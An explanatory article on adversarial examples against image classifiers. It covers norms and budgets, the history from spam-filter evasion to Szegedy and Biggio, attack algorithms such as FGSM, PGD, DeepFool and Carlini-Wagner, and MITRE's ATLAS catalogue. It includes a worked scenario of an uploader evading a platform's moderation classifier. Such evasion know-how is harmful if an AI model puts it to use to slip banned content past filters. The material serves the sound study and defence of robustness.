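# Adversarial examples against image classifiers and their place in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue

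## Image classifiers, small perturbations and threat catalogues

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still sees what it shows. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by adding a faint pattern that shifted each number in the picture up or down by 0.007. They calculated the pattern from GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, though a person sees no difference between them, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the pictures. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy,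 Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had introduced the term "adversarial example" a year earlier.

On the scale that GoogLeNet uses, 0.007 is slightly less than the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* notes that the change affects the 32-bit numbers that enter the network but not the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the altered panda as a normal 8-bit file would therefore restore the original. The example is a good demonstration but would make a poor attack, because fooling a classifier through an uploaded file requires changes that the file can hold. A common limit in later research, 8/255, allows eight such steps.

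### Pictures as numbers, classifiers as functions

A computer represents a colour picture as a list of numbers, with three for each pixel: red, green and blue. An 8-bit file stores each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Every picture of that size is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and altering the picture moves the point.

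A classifier is a function f from that list to a list of scores, one for each class it knows:

f(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x), …)

The label is the class with the highest score. Most image networks finish with a step called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these numbers as confidence, but the gibbon's 99.3% measures only how far its score stands above the others, not whether the label is right.

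The function contains a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training sets them. For that, developers need a measure of how wrong the network is on a given picture, which they call the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy:

J(x, y) = −log p(y)

Here y is the correct class and p(y) is the network's confidence in it. For the original panda image, p(y) was 0.577 and the loss was about 0.55. For the altered image, the network assigned 99.3% to "gibbon", which left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss was at least 4.96.

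The gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes. It is a list g with one entry for each value in the picture, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If δ is a small change to the picture, then

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃ + …

Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker uses the same standard procedure to compute the gradient with respect to the image, then alters the image to increase the loss, leaving the weights unchanged.

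The last piece is the decision boundary, the set of points where the two leading classes tie:

fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x)

A decision boundary separates the images a classifier labels i from those it labels j. Goodfellow and his co-authors found that, in at least one direction, the boundary between "panda" and "gibbon" lies very close to a clear photograph of a panda, although one would expect it to be far away.

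### The definition, and how to measure "small"

In its strict form the definition has three parts. Let y be the correct class of a picture x that the classifier gets right. An adversarial example is a picture x′ such that

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the highest-scoring class of f(x′) is not y.

The difference δ is the perturbation. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the perturbation's size, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. *SDM* (2026), a paper on testing robustness, gives essentially this definition. The perturbed image must also remain valid, so attackers clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Szegedy and his co-authors had instead looked for the smallest δ that produces a chosen wrong label, which measures how near the boundary is. Checking whether the boundary lies within a stated distance is easier to turn into a test that different researchers can repeat.

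Four norms are in common use. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of values that change at all. (L0 is not a norm in the mathematician's sense, though everyone in the field calls it one.)

The L∞ and L2 norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. In a 32 × 32 colour image with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, changing all 3,072 values by the full amount gives the maximum L2 length, 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same L2 length, √3, or about 1.73, but it changes three values by 1 each, which far exceeds the L∞ budget.

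| Norm | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L0 | 3,072 | 3 |

Measured by L2, the two are practically the same size. By L∞ the single pixel is 32 times larger, and by L0 it is about a thousand times smaller. A budget is therefore meaningless unless the norm is stated. Its meaning also depends on the picture size. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, the same 8/255 in L∞ allows an L2 length of about 12.2. A classifier that withstands attacks in one norm does not necessarily withstand them in another. For that reason, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a study of classifiers that read ballots, uses six different norm-limited attacks.

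All these norms are imperfect proxies for whether a person still sees the same thing, which is harder to measure. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a viewer, but it changes most of the pixel values and can produce a large δ in every norm. Broader definitions set no numerical limit on the change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the formula, but *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) credits Goodfellow with a definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data*, an entry in the catalogue described below, treats a modification "constrained in magnitude or location" as typical, but allows that some attackers will not care whether people notice.

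It also matters who picks ε. One setting in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) is a platform whose classifier flags uploads that break its rules, where a user alters a banned picture just enough to escape the flag while people can still recognise it. The defender chooses an L2 budget and announces it as the level of protection, but the uploader has no reason to stay within it. If a change of twice that size still leaves the picture recognisable, the uploader will make it, and the announced protection does not apply.

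### Errors, noise, poisoning and backdoors

A classifier's low error rate on unaltered pictures doesn't show how well it will do on slightly altered ones. Szegedy's group trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.64% of unseen digits and none of the digits it had trained on. The group then computed a perturbation for each training picture. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root-mean-square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on those pictures to zero. Over the 784 pixels of a digit, that is an L2 length of about 1.6.

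Random noise of the same strength causes almost no errors. On the same network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice the size of the adversarial distortion, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the pictures. In another comparison, Szegedy and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 1. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The gradient formula explains most of this. Random changes raise the loss through some pixels and lower it through others, and on average the terms cancel, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. An attacker gives each δᵢ the same sign as gᵢ, so every term raises the loss.

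A network can assign a picture that looks like nothing at all to some class with high confidence. KDnuggets calls such pictures "rubbish class" examples. They differ from images altered by small perturbations because they have no correct label to begin with.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished model. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples so that training produces a damaged model. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the weights. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data and weights alone and manipulates only the inputs to the finished model.

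A backdoor is easy to confuse with evasion because both end with the attacker submitting an altered image. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first poisons the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears, such as a small square of white pixels. Later the attacker adds that square to a picture and gets the label. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test inputs. Vetting the training data can prevent a backdoor, but it will not stop evasion, which exploits a weakness that remains after ordinary training on clean data.

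An adversarial example is the input an attacker makes to carry out an evasion attack, though writers often use the two terms as synonyms. After the uploader computes an adversarial example at home, the evasion happens when the platform's classifier lets it through.

### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient directly. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial service, but researchers still assume it, mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face, as the NIST taxonomy explains.

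An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, and the amount of information in those outputs makes a large difference. Some services return a confidence score for every class, so the attacker can see a score fall slightly as the image changes. In the most restrictive version, which *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) adopts, the service returns only the top label. "Grey-box" cases fall between white-box and black-box access, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

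An attacker can also prepare without querying the target. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, a tendency known as transfer. The uploader can therefore download a public classifier as a proxy model, compute δ on it with full white-box access, and send the finished picture to the platform. *DASH* (2025) treats this setting as stricter for the attacker than black-box querying, because the target gives no feedback while the attacker is preparing the picture. The attacker also leaves the fewest traces this way, since the platform may see only one upload.

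An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label t. The untargeted attacker raises J(x′, y) to move the picture away from its correct class, and the targeted attacker lowers J(x′, t) to move it towards the chosen class, within the same budget. The targeted goal is more demanding because every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one, though not every untargeted success produces t. The panda attack was untargeted, since the calculation only pushed the picture away from "panda" and the resulting label happened to be "gibbon". The two goals coincide for a filter with only two classes, "allowed" and "banned".

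### What a threat catalogue is for

The people who defend a platform like this one are mostly security staff, and they need to know which attacks exist, what they are called, whether anybody has carried them out, and what helps against them. A threat catalogue collects this information. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, on ATT&CK, its long-standing catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. MITRE describes ATLAS as a "living knowledge base" that draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security teams. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) explains that ATLAS mainly distinguishes between tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques, which are the methods for reaching them. For example, an attacker whose goal is to get past a defence might use the technique of crafting adversarial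 data. Doing this by transfer from a proxy model is a more specific form of the technique, which ATLAS would call a sub-technique. The catalogue also includes mitigations, which can prevent or detect a technique, and case studies, which describe individual incidents and exercises step by step in terms of the techniques involved. The September 2025 release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Image classifiers account for only part of these, and MITRE (2026) has recently put much effort into language models and AI agents.

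## How adversarial examples were discovered

Spammers were altering messages to get past classifiers about ten years before Goodfellow and his co-authors altered the panda image. The standard spam filter of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail, then adds up the scores. Spammers responded by adding harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, in which the adversary is penalized for each change to a message and rewarded for each spam that gets through.

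A naive Bayes filter blocks a message when

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + … > T

where wᵢ is the score that word i contributes and T is a threshold. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the sum down to T, which Dalvi and colleagues call the "minimum cost camouflage". If the changes cost more than the reward, the adversary leaves the message alone, because a spam that no longer sells anything is worthless. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, but rounding the scores gives a good approximation quickly.

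The researchers tried this on 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, which took the adversary's best move into account, missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary instead swapped words for synonyms, the second filter missed 164 spams and the ordinary filter missed 408. These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary knows the filter's scores. When the two sides kept taking turns, their strategies kept changing. The filter learned to distrust the words that spammers were adding, spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful to spammers again.

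Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers rarely know a filter's scores. Their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and learns more about the filter by sending test messages. The adversary tries to find a message that passes and differs as little as possible from the original spam, without reconstructing the whole filter. Lowd and Meek asked whether the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, the usual theoretical standard for an efficient method.

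For linear filters with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that it does, and that the adversary can get as close to the minimum cost as it likes. Word filters are harder because a word is either present or absent. Even determining whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. But the adversary doesn't need to know which words matter. It starts from the legitimate message, treats every difference from the spam as a change, and tries to undo the changes one at a time or replace two of them with one, keeping each step that still gets past the filter. Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

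They tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries. Against a maximum-entropy filter, another linear type, the median attack changed 12 words and took about 10,000 queries. These medians exclude runs in which the adversary never found a word that changed the verdict, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. An attacker who sees only an image classifier's top label faces much the same problem.

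### Gradients against malware detectors

According to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 history of the field, researchers knew by 2010 that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and many hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this. Their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure is little evidence of how a nonlinear one would fare against an attack designed for it.

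Šrndić and Laskov then joined Biggio's group to build such an attack. The result was *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, a 2013 paper that the authors put online in 2017. Its main targets were small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest possible margin and can draw curved boundaries. Each computes a score g(x) that is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker solves

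minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance from the original file and d_max is the budget. The attacker computes the gradient of g with respect to the input, takes a small step that lowers g, and moves back to the edge of the budget if the step went too far. This repeats until g stops falling. The group adapted the idea from a technique that Golland had published in 2002, a debt that *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a follow-up, also records.

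The attack continues past the decision boundary, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that had only just crossed. It can get stuck where g is flat and the gradient gives no direction, so Biggio and colleagues added a "mimicry" term that pulls the file towards known legitimate ones.

They first demonstrated the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by altering a "3" so that a linear SVM read it as a "7". They limited the total change (the L1 distance) to 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the SVM reliably misread the altered picture, though it only weakly resembled a 7. Adding mimicry made the picture look like a blend of the two digits.

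The PDF experiment was closer to a real attack. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content can break a PDF. Five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear SVM, while a nonlinear SVM required somewhat more. Neural networks looked much more robust until the researchers added the mimicry term to the attack, which showed that the plain version had mostly been getting stuck in flat regions.

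In another version of the experiment, the attacker did not have the detector. Biggio and colleagues trained a proxy model on 100 files, which they labelled by querying the detector, and computed the changes on the proxy. The success rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge of the detector.

### Szegedy's group and deep image networks

Szegedy and his co-authors, most of them at Google and New York University, were trying to understand what deep networks learn. A common method was to pick one unit, collect the pictures that activated it most, and look for what they had in common. They found that the pictures that most activated random combinations of units formed groups that seemed just as meaningful. This cast doubt on the idea that individual units stand for particular features.

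They also questioned the seemingly reasonable assumption that a network that recognises a picture will recognise every picture very close to it. The group looked for the smallest changes to a picture that would alter the network's label. Biggio and Roli, citing a talk by Goodfellow, write that the researchers expected the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes the group found were almost invisible.

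For a picture x and a chosen wrong label t, the problem was to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

where f here gives the label itself. Solving this exactly is generally hard, because the condition on the label is all or nothing. The group replaced it with the loss, which changes smoothly:

minimise c|δ| + J(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

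The number c sets the weight of the perturbation's size relative to the loss for label t. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may not produce t, while a small c produces t with a larger perturbation than necessary. The group therefore searched over c for a small perturbation that still produced the label. For each value they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves, with a "box" constraint that kept pixel values within their limits. A neural network's loss may have more than one low point, so the result only approximates the smallest perturbation.

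The method worked on every network and every picture the group tried. Besides several small digit classifiers, they attacked AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and a network with about a billion weights trained on unlabelled YouTube images. They distorted photographs of various objects so that AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps of an 8-bit file, roughly a ninth of what the digit network described earlier required. They also trained a car detector on the YouTube network's output and made it miss cars that it had recognised.

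Simple linear classifiers failed too. The most resistant one needed an average distortion of 0.14, but it misread 20% of unaltered test digits.

The group expected the exact pattern of a perturbation to depend on chance details of training, so that it would fool only the network they computed it for. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. They then altered test digits to fool A and gave them to all three networks.

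| Test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Network C had never seen network A's training images, yet it misclassified 43% of the adversarial examples when their distortions were enlarged. The effect on C was weak at the smallest distortion size, where its error rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.1% on unaltered digits. The paper measured transfer only between small networks that classify digits, so it left open how well the effect carried over between large photograph classifiers.

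### Who was first

Biggio and Roli object to histories that start the field with Szegedy's paper. They date its start to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and argue that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered much that security researchers already knew, including repeated gradient steps and attacks through proxy models. They have a stake in this history, since both co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper. But the reference lists support them on one point, since neither Szegedy's paper nor the one Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote a year later cites Dalvi, Lowd and Meek, or Biggio.

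Biggio and Roli call the two findings of 2013 a "parallel discovery" from different starting points, since Biggio's group wanted to evade detectors and Szegedy's group wanted to interpret networks. *Wild Patterns* overstates their own result when it credits the 2013 evasion paper with the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms. The classifier in the MNIST experiment was linear, and the nonlinear targets were PDF detectors.

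Judging by the papers, evasion was an established subject by 2013, and Biggio's group had shown that gradients and proxy models work against nonlinear classifiers. Szegedy's group showed that changes too small to see could make even the best deep networks of the time give a photograph almost any label. They also showed that adversarial examples transfer more broadly. Their networks made the same errors despite separate training data and, in some cases, different designs, whereas Biggio's proxy was the same type of classifier as its target and was trained on the target's answers.

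The two starting points also led to different ideas of a good attack. Szegedy wanted the smallest perturbation because it measures how unstable a network is. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal, because a real attacker would alter the image as much as the attack allows to make the error as certain as possible. Szegedy's results support this view, since the enlarged perturbation fooled C far more often than the smallest one.

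### From a curiosity to a research field

Szegedy's group mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit network, which reduced its error on ordinary test digits to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for similar networks trained in the usual way. Doing this on a larger scale was impractical because L-BFGS was slow, as it had to solve an optimisation problem for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made it practical in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation per picture.

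Once adversarial examples took little computation to generate, the subject became useful to people with no interest in security. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new examples throughout training and reduced a digit-recognition network's ordinary test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version averaged 0.782%, about level with the best published result for that form of the task. They also proposed a simple, testable explanation for the effect, and concluded from it that modern classifiers were like a "Potemkin village", convincing on natural pictures but easily exposed elsewhere. At least two other groups were already working on more resistant models in 2014, though none had matched the best accuracy on unaltered pictures. By late 2017 Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 preprints on the subject from the previous two years.

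The image classifiers in the 2013 and 2014 papers were research models, and neither paper reports an attack on a working product. But image classifiers had faced real adversaries before. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began hiding their text inside pictures in 2005. When filters began extracting the text, spammers covered it with random noise, and defenders turned to classifiers trained on the pictures' visual features. Deep networks then spread image recognition well beyond spam. Many vision researchers were using the networks' internal features to judge how similar two pictures look, and Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples called this practice into question. By 2017, Biggio and Roli listed self-driving cars and robots among the systems that relied on object recognition.

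## Computing a perturbation from the classifier's gradient

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient g, but must then turn it into a perturbation that fits the budget. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, and many later attacks repeat that step or apply it to a different loss.

### The fast gradient sign method

A small change δ raises the loss by approximately g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, and an L∞ budget of ε lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others are. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately, setting δᵢ to ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Each term then equals ε|gᵢ|, and the whole perturbation is

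δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where ∇ₓJ is the usual notation for g. The loss rises by about ε‖g‖₁, the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, because moving it adds nothing to the L∞ norm.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used the method on MNIST digits with ε = 0.25. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, another maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered photographs at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

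These budgets are large by later standards. A change of 0.25 is about 64 steps in an 8-bit file. The researchers justify it because MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 images had been preprocessed, which rescaled their values, so their budget of 0.1 isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

### A linear example

The approximation is exact for a linear classifier, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a platform's filter reads grey pictures of 100 × 100 pixels and computes the score

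s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

It blocks a picture if the score is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the uploader's picture scores 0.5.

With ε = 0.01, the uploader darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and 10,000 of them lower it by 1. In general the shift is ε‖w‖₁, here 0.01 × 100. If the uploader chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical shift would be ε‖w‖₂ = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller, and it would be as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

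The picture needs a shift of only 0.5, so ε = 0.005 is enough to reach the boundary and anything larger crosses it. That is about 1.3 steps of an 8-bit file. To reach the boundary with whole steps, the uploader would move 2,750 pixels by two steps and the other 7,250 by one. (This assumes that the pixels have room to move, since a black pixel can't get any darker.)

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a real linear classifier, a logistic regression that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% at ε = 0.25. No other perturbation within that limit could have raised its loss more.

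### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of a deep network changes as the picture changes, so a long step can overshoot. Take a single pixel value a, and suppose that changing it by a raises the loss by

a − 25a²

The slope of the loss at a = 0 is positive, so with a budget of 0.04 the fast gradient sign method moves the pixel by the full 0.04. But the loss peaks at a = 0.02, where it is 0.01 above its starting value, and returns to that value at a = 0.04. An attacker who takes steps of 0.01 and recomputes the slope after each one stops at the peak. With thousands of pixels, changing one pixel can also reverse the effect of changing another.

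Measurements on ImageNet are consistent with overshooting. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the one-step method produced error rates of around 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 pixel levels, so making the budget sixteen times larger made little difference.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to take many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of robustness. Under an L∞ budget it works as follows:

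1. Start from the original picture plus random noise that lies within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget, which under L∞ means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and then to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and keep the best picture found.

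As a formula, each round computes

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

where Π is the projection. The name says "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. The random start lets the attacker run the whole procedure several times from different places, in case one run ends on a poor local peak.

The extra computation matters most against networks that are somewhat resistant to attack. Mądry's group made a CIFAR-10 network harder to fool by training it on PGD examples, then attacked it with L∞ perturbations of up to 8 pixel levels.

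| Attack | Accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Testing this network only with the one-step method would have overestimated its robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The error can be much larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples with a large budget, the networks learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. For small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same images as many steps.

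To see whether PGD was missing better solutions, the group ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final pictures lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-only attack would find much higher losses than PGD does. Restarts still made some difference in their tests, lowering a digit classifier's accuracy from 93.2% against a single 40-step run to 90.4% when the attacker could choose the best of 20 runs.

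### Targeted attacks

The fast gradient sign method can also aim at a chosen label t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the two versions side by side:

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ in the label inside the loss as well as the sign in front of it, and the change of label changes the direction of the step. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss for class y with respect to the score of class i is pᵢ, or pᵢ − 1 if i is y, where pᵢ is the network's confidence in class i. An untargeted attack therefore lowers the score of the correct class and raises the others in proportion to the network's current confidence in them. Most of the increase goes to the runner-up, so untargeted attacks tend to end in a similar class. A targeted attack raises the score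 of the target class t, however unlikely t is at the start, and mostly lowers the score of whichever class is leading.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured how much harder the targeted goal is. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, on 1,000 pictures it had labelled correctly. Each attack could use as large an L∞ budget as it needed.

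| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated signed steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The one-step attack moves the original picture along a straight line. The line soon leaves the correct class's region but rarely passes through the target class's region, and a larger perturbation budget only moves the picture further along the same line. An attack with repeated steps can turn towards the target class because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

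### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD limits the size of the perturbation and looks for the highest loss within that limit. Two other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy's L-BFGS attack did, but are faster or more accurate.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the fact that the distance to a linear boundary has an exact formula. If s(x) = w·x + b and the boundary is where s is zero, the nearest boundary point lies at an L2 distance of

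|s(x)| / ‖w‖₂

and the perturbation that reaches it is

δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the platform example, the distance is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. For the L∞ norm, the formula divides by ‖w‖₁ instead, which gives 0.5 / 100 = 0.005, the same budget as before.

For a deep network, DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current picture and moves to where the boundary would be if the approximation held. It then computes a new approximation there and repeats the process until the label changes. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to the boundary of every other class k,

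|fₖ(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖₂

and heads for the nearest. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the attacker enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. DeepFool cannot aim at a chosen label, and nothing guarantees that it finds the smallest perturbation, because it always heads for the boundary that looks nearest at the moment.

On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, against 2.4% for L-BFGS, and DeepFool took 1.1 seconds while L-BFGS took more than 50. On GoogLeNet, the average was 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The GoogLeNet comparison favours DeepFool because the fast gradient sign method limits the L∞ norm of its perturbations, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured them in L2. They also used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images,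 whereas DeepFool adapted its perturbation to each image.

Carlini and Wagner kept the general form of Szegedy's problem and changed the part that rewards misclassification. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

h(x′) = max(largest score of any class other than t − fₜ(x′), −κ)

The scores are the inputs to softmax. With κ = 0, the penalty h is positive while another class scores higher than t and zero otherwise. Once h is zero, the attack only tries to shrink δ. With a larger κ, the attack keeps increasing t's lead until it is at least κ. An uploader who computes the picture on a proxy model has reason to want the larger lead, because the platform's model may have a different decision boundary.

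A large c favours getting the label over keeping the change small, because c multiplies the penalty. In Szegedy's version, c multiplied the perturbation's size instead. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works was usually the best choice, and they search for it in 20 rounds, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, they write each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and optimise v.

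They compared seven penalties on MNIST and found that the choice strongly affected how often the attack succeeded. The attack always reached its target when the penalty used the difference between raw scores, as h does. When the penalty used the same difference between softmax outputs, the attack succeeded for 44% of random targets and 18% of the hardest ones. Softmax outputs hardly respond to small changes when the network is confident. For one penalty computed after softmax, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large for the rest of it.

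Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attacks on Inception v3 had an average L2 perturbation of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Changing about 6,700 of the picture's 268,203 values by one 8-bit step would give an L2 length of 0.32. Unlike the altered panda, their pictures still work after being saved, because the researchers rounded every value to a whole step and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked. Most of their attacks were 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones in the same norm, though none took more than a few minutes per picture. To make the attack untargeted, the manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) changes only the penalty.

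### What each norm permits

The choice of norm decides which small change raises the loss most. To a first approximation, the best uses of a budget ε are:

| Norm | Best perturbation | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Change every value by ε | ε‖g‖₁ |
| L2 | Change each value in proportion to its gradient | ε‖g‖₂ |
| L1 | Spend everything on the value with the largest gradient | ε × largest absolute gradient |

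Under L1, the attacker can change a pixel only until it is fully black or white, and then changes the one with the next-largest gradient. L0 counts every changed pixel equally, however large the change.

L0 has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner run their L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they restore the pixel that contributed least and prevent further changes to it, stopping when the attack no longer works. For L∞, penalising only the largest change lets the others grow, and the search swings back and forth between them. They instead penalise every change above a threshold, which they lower by 10% after each success.

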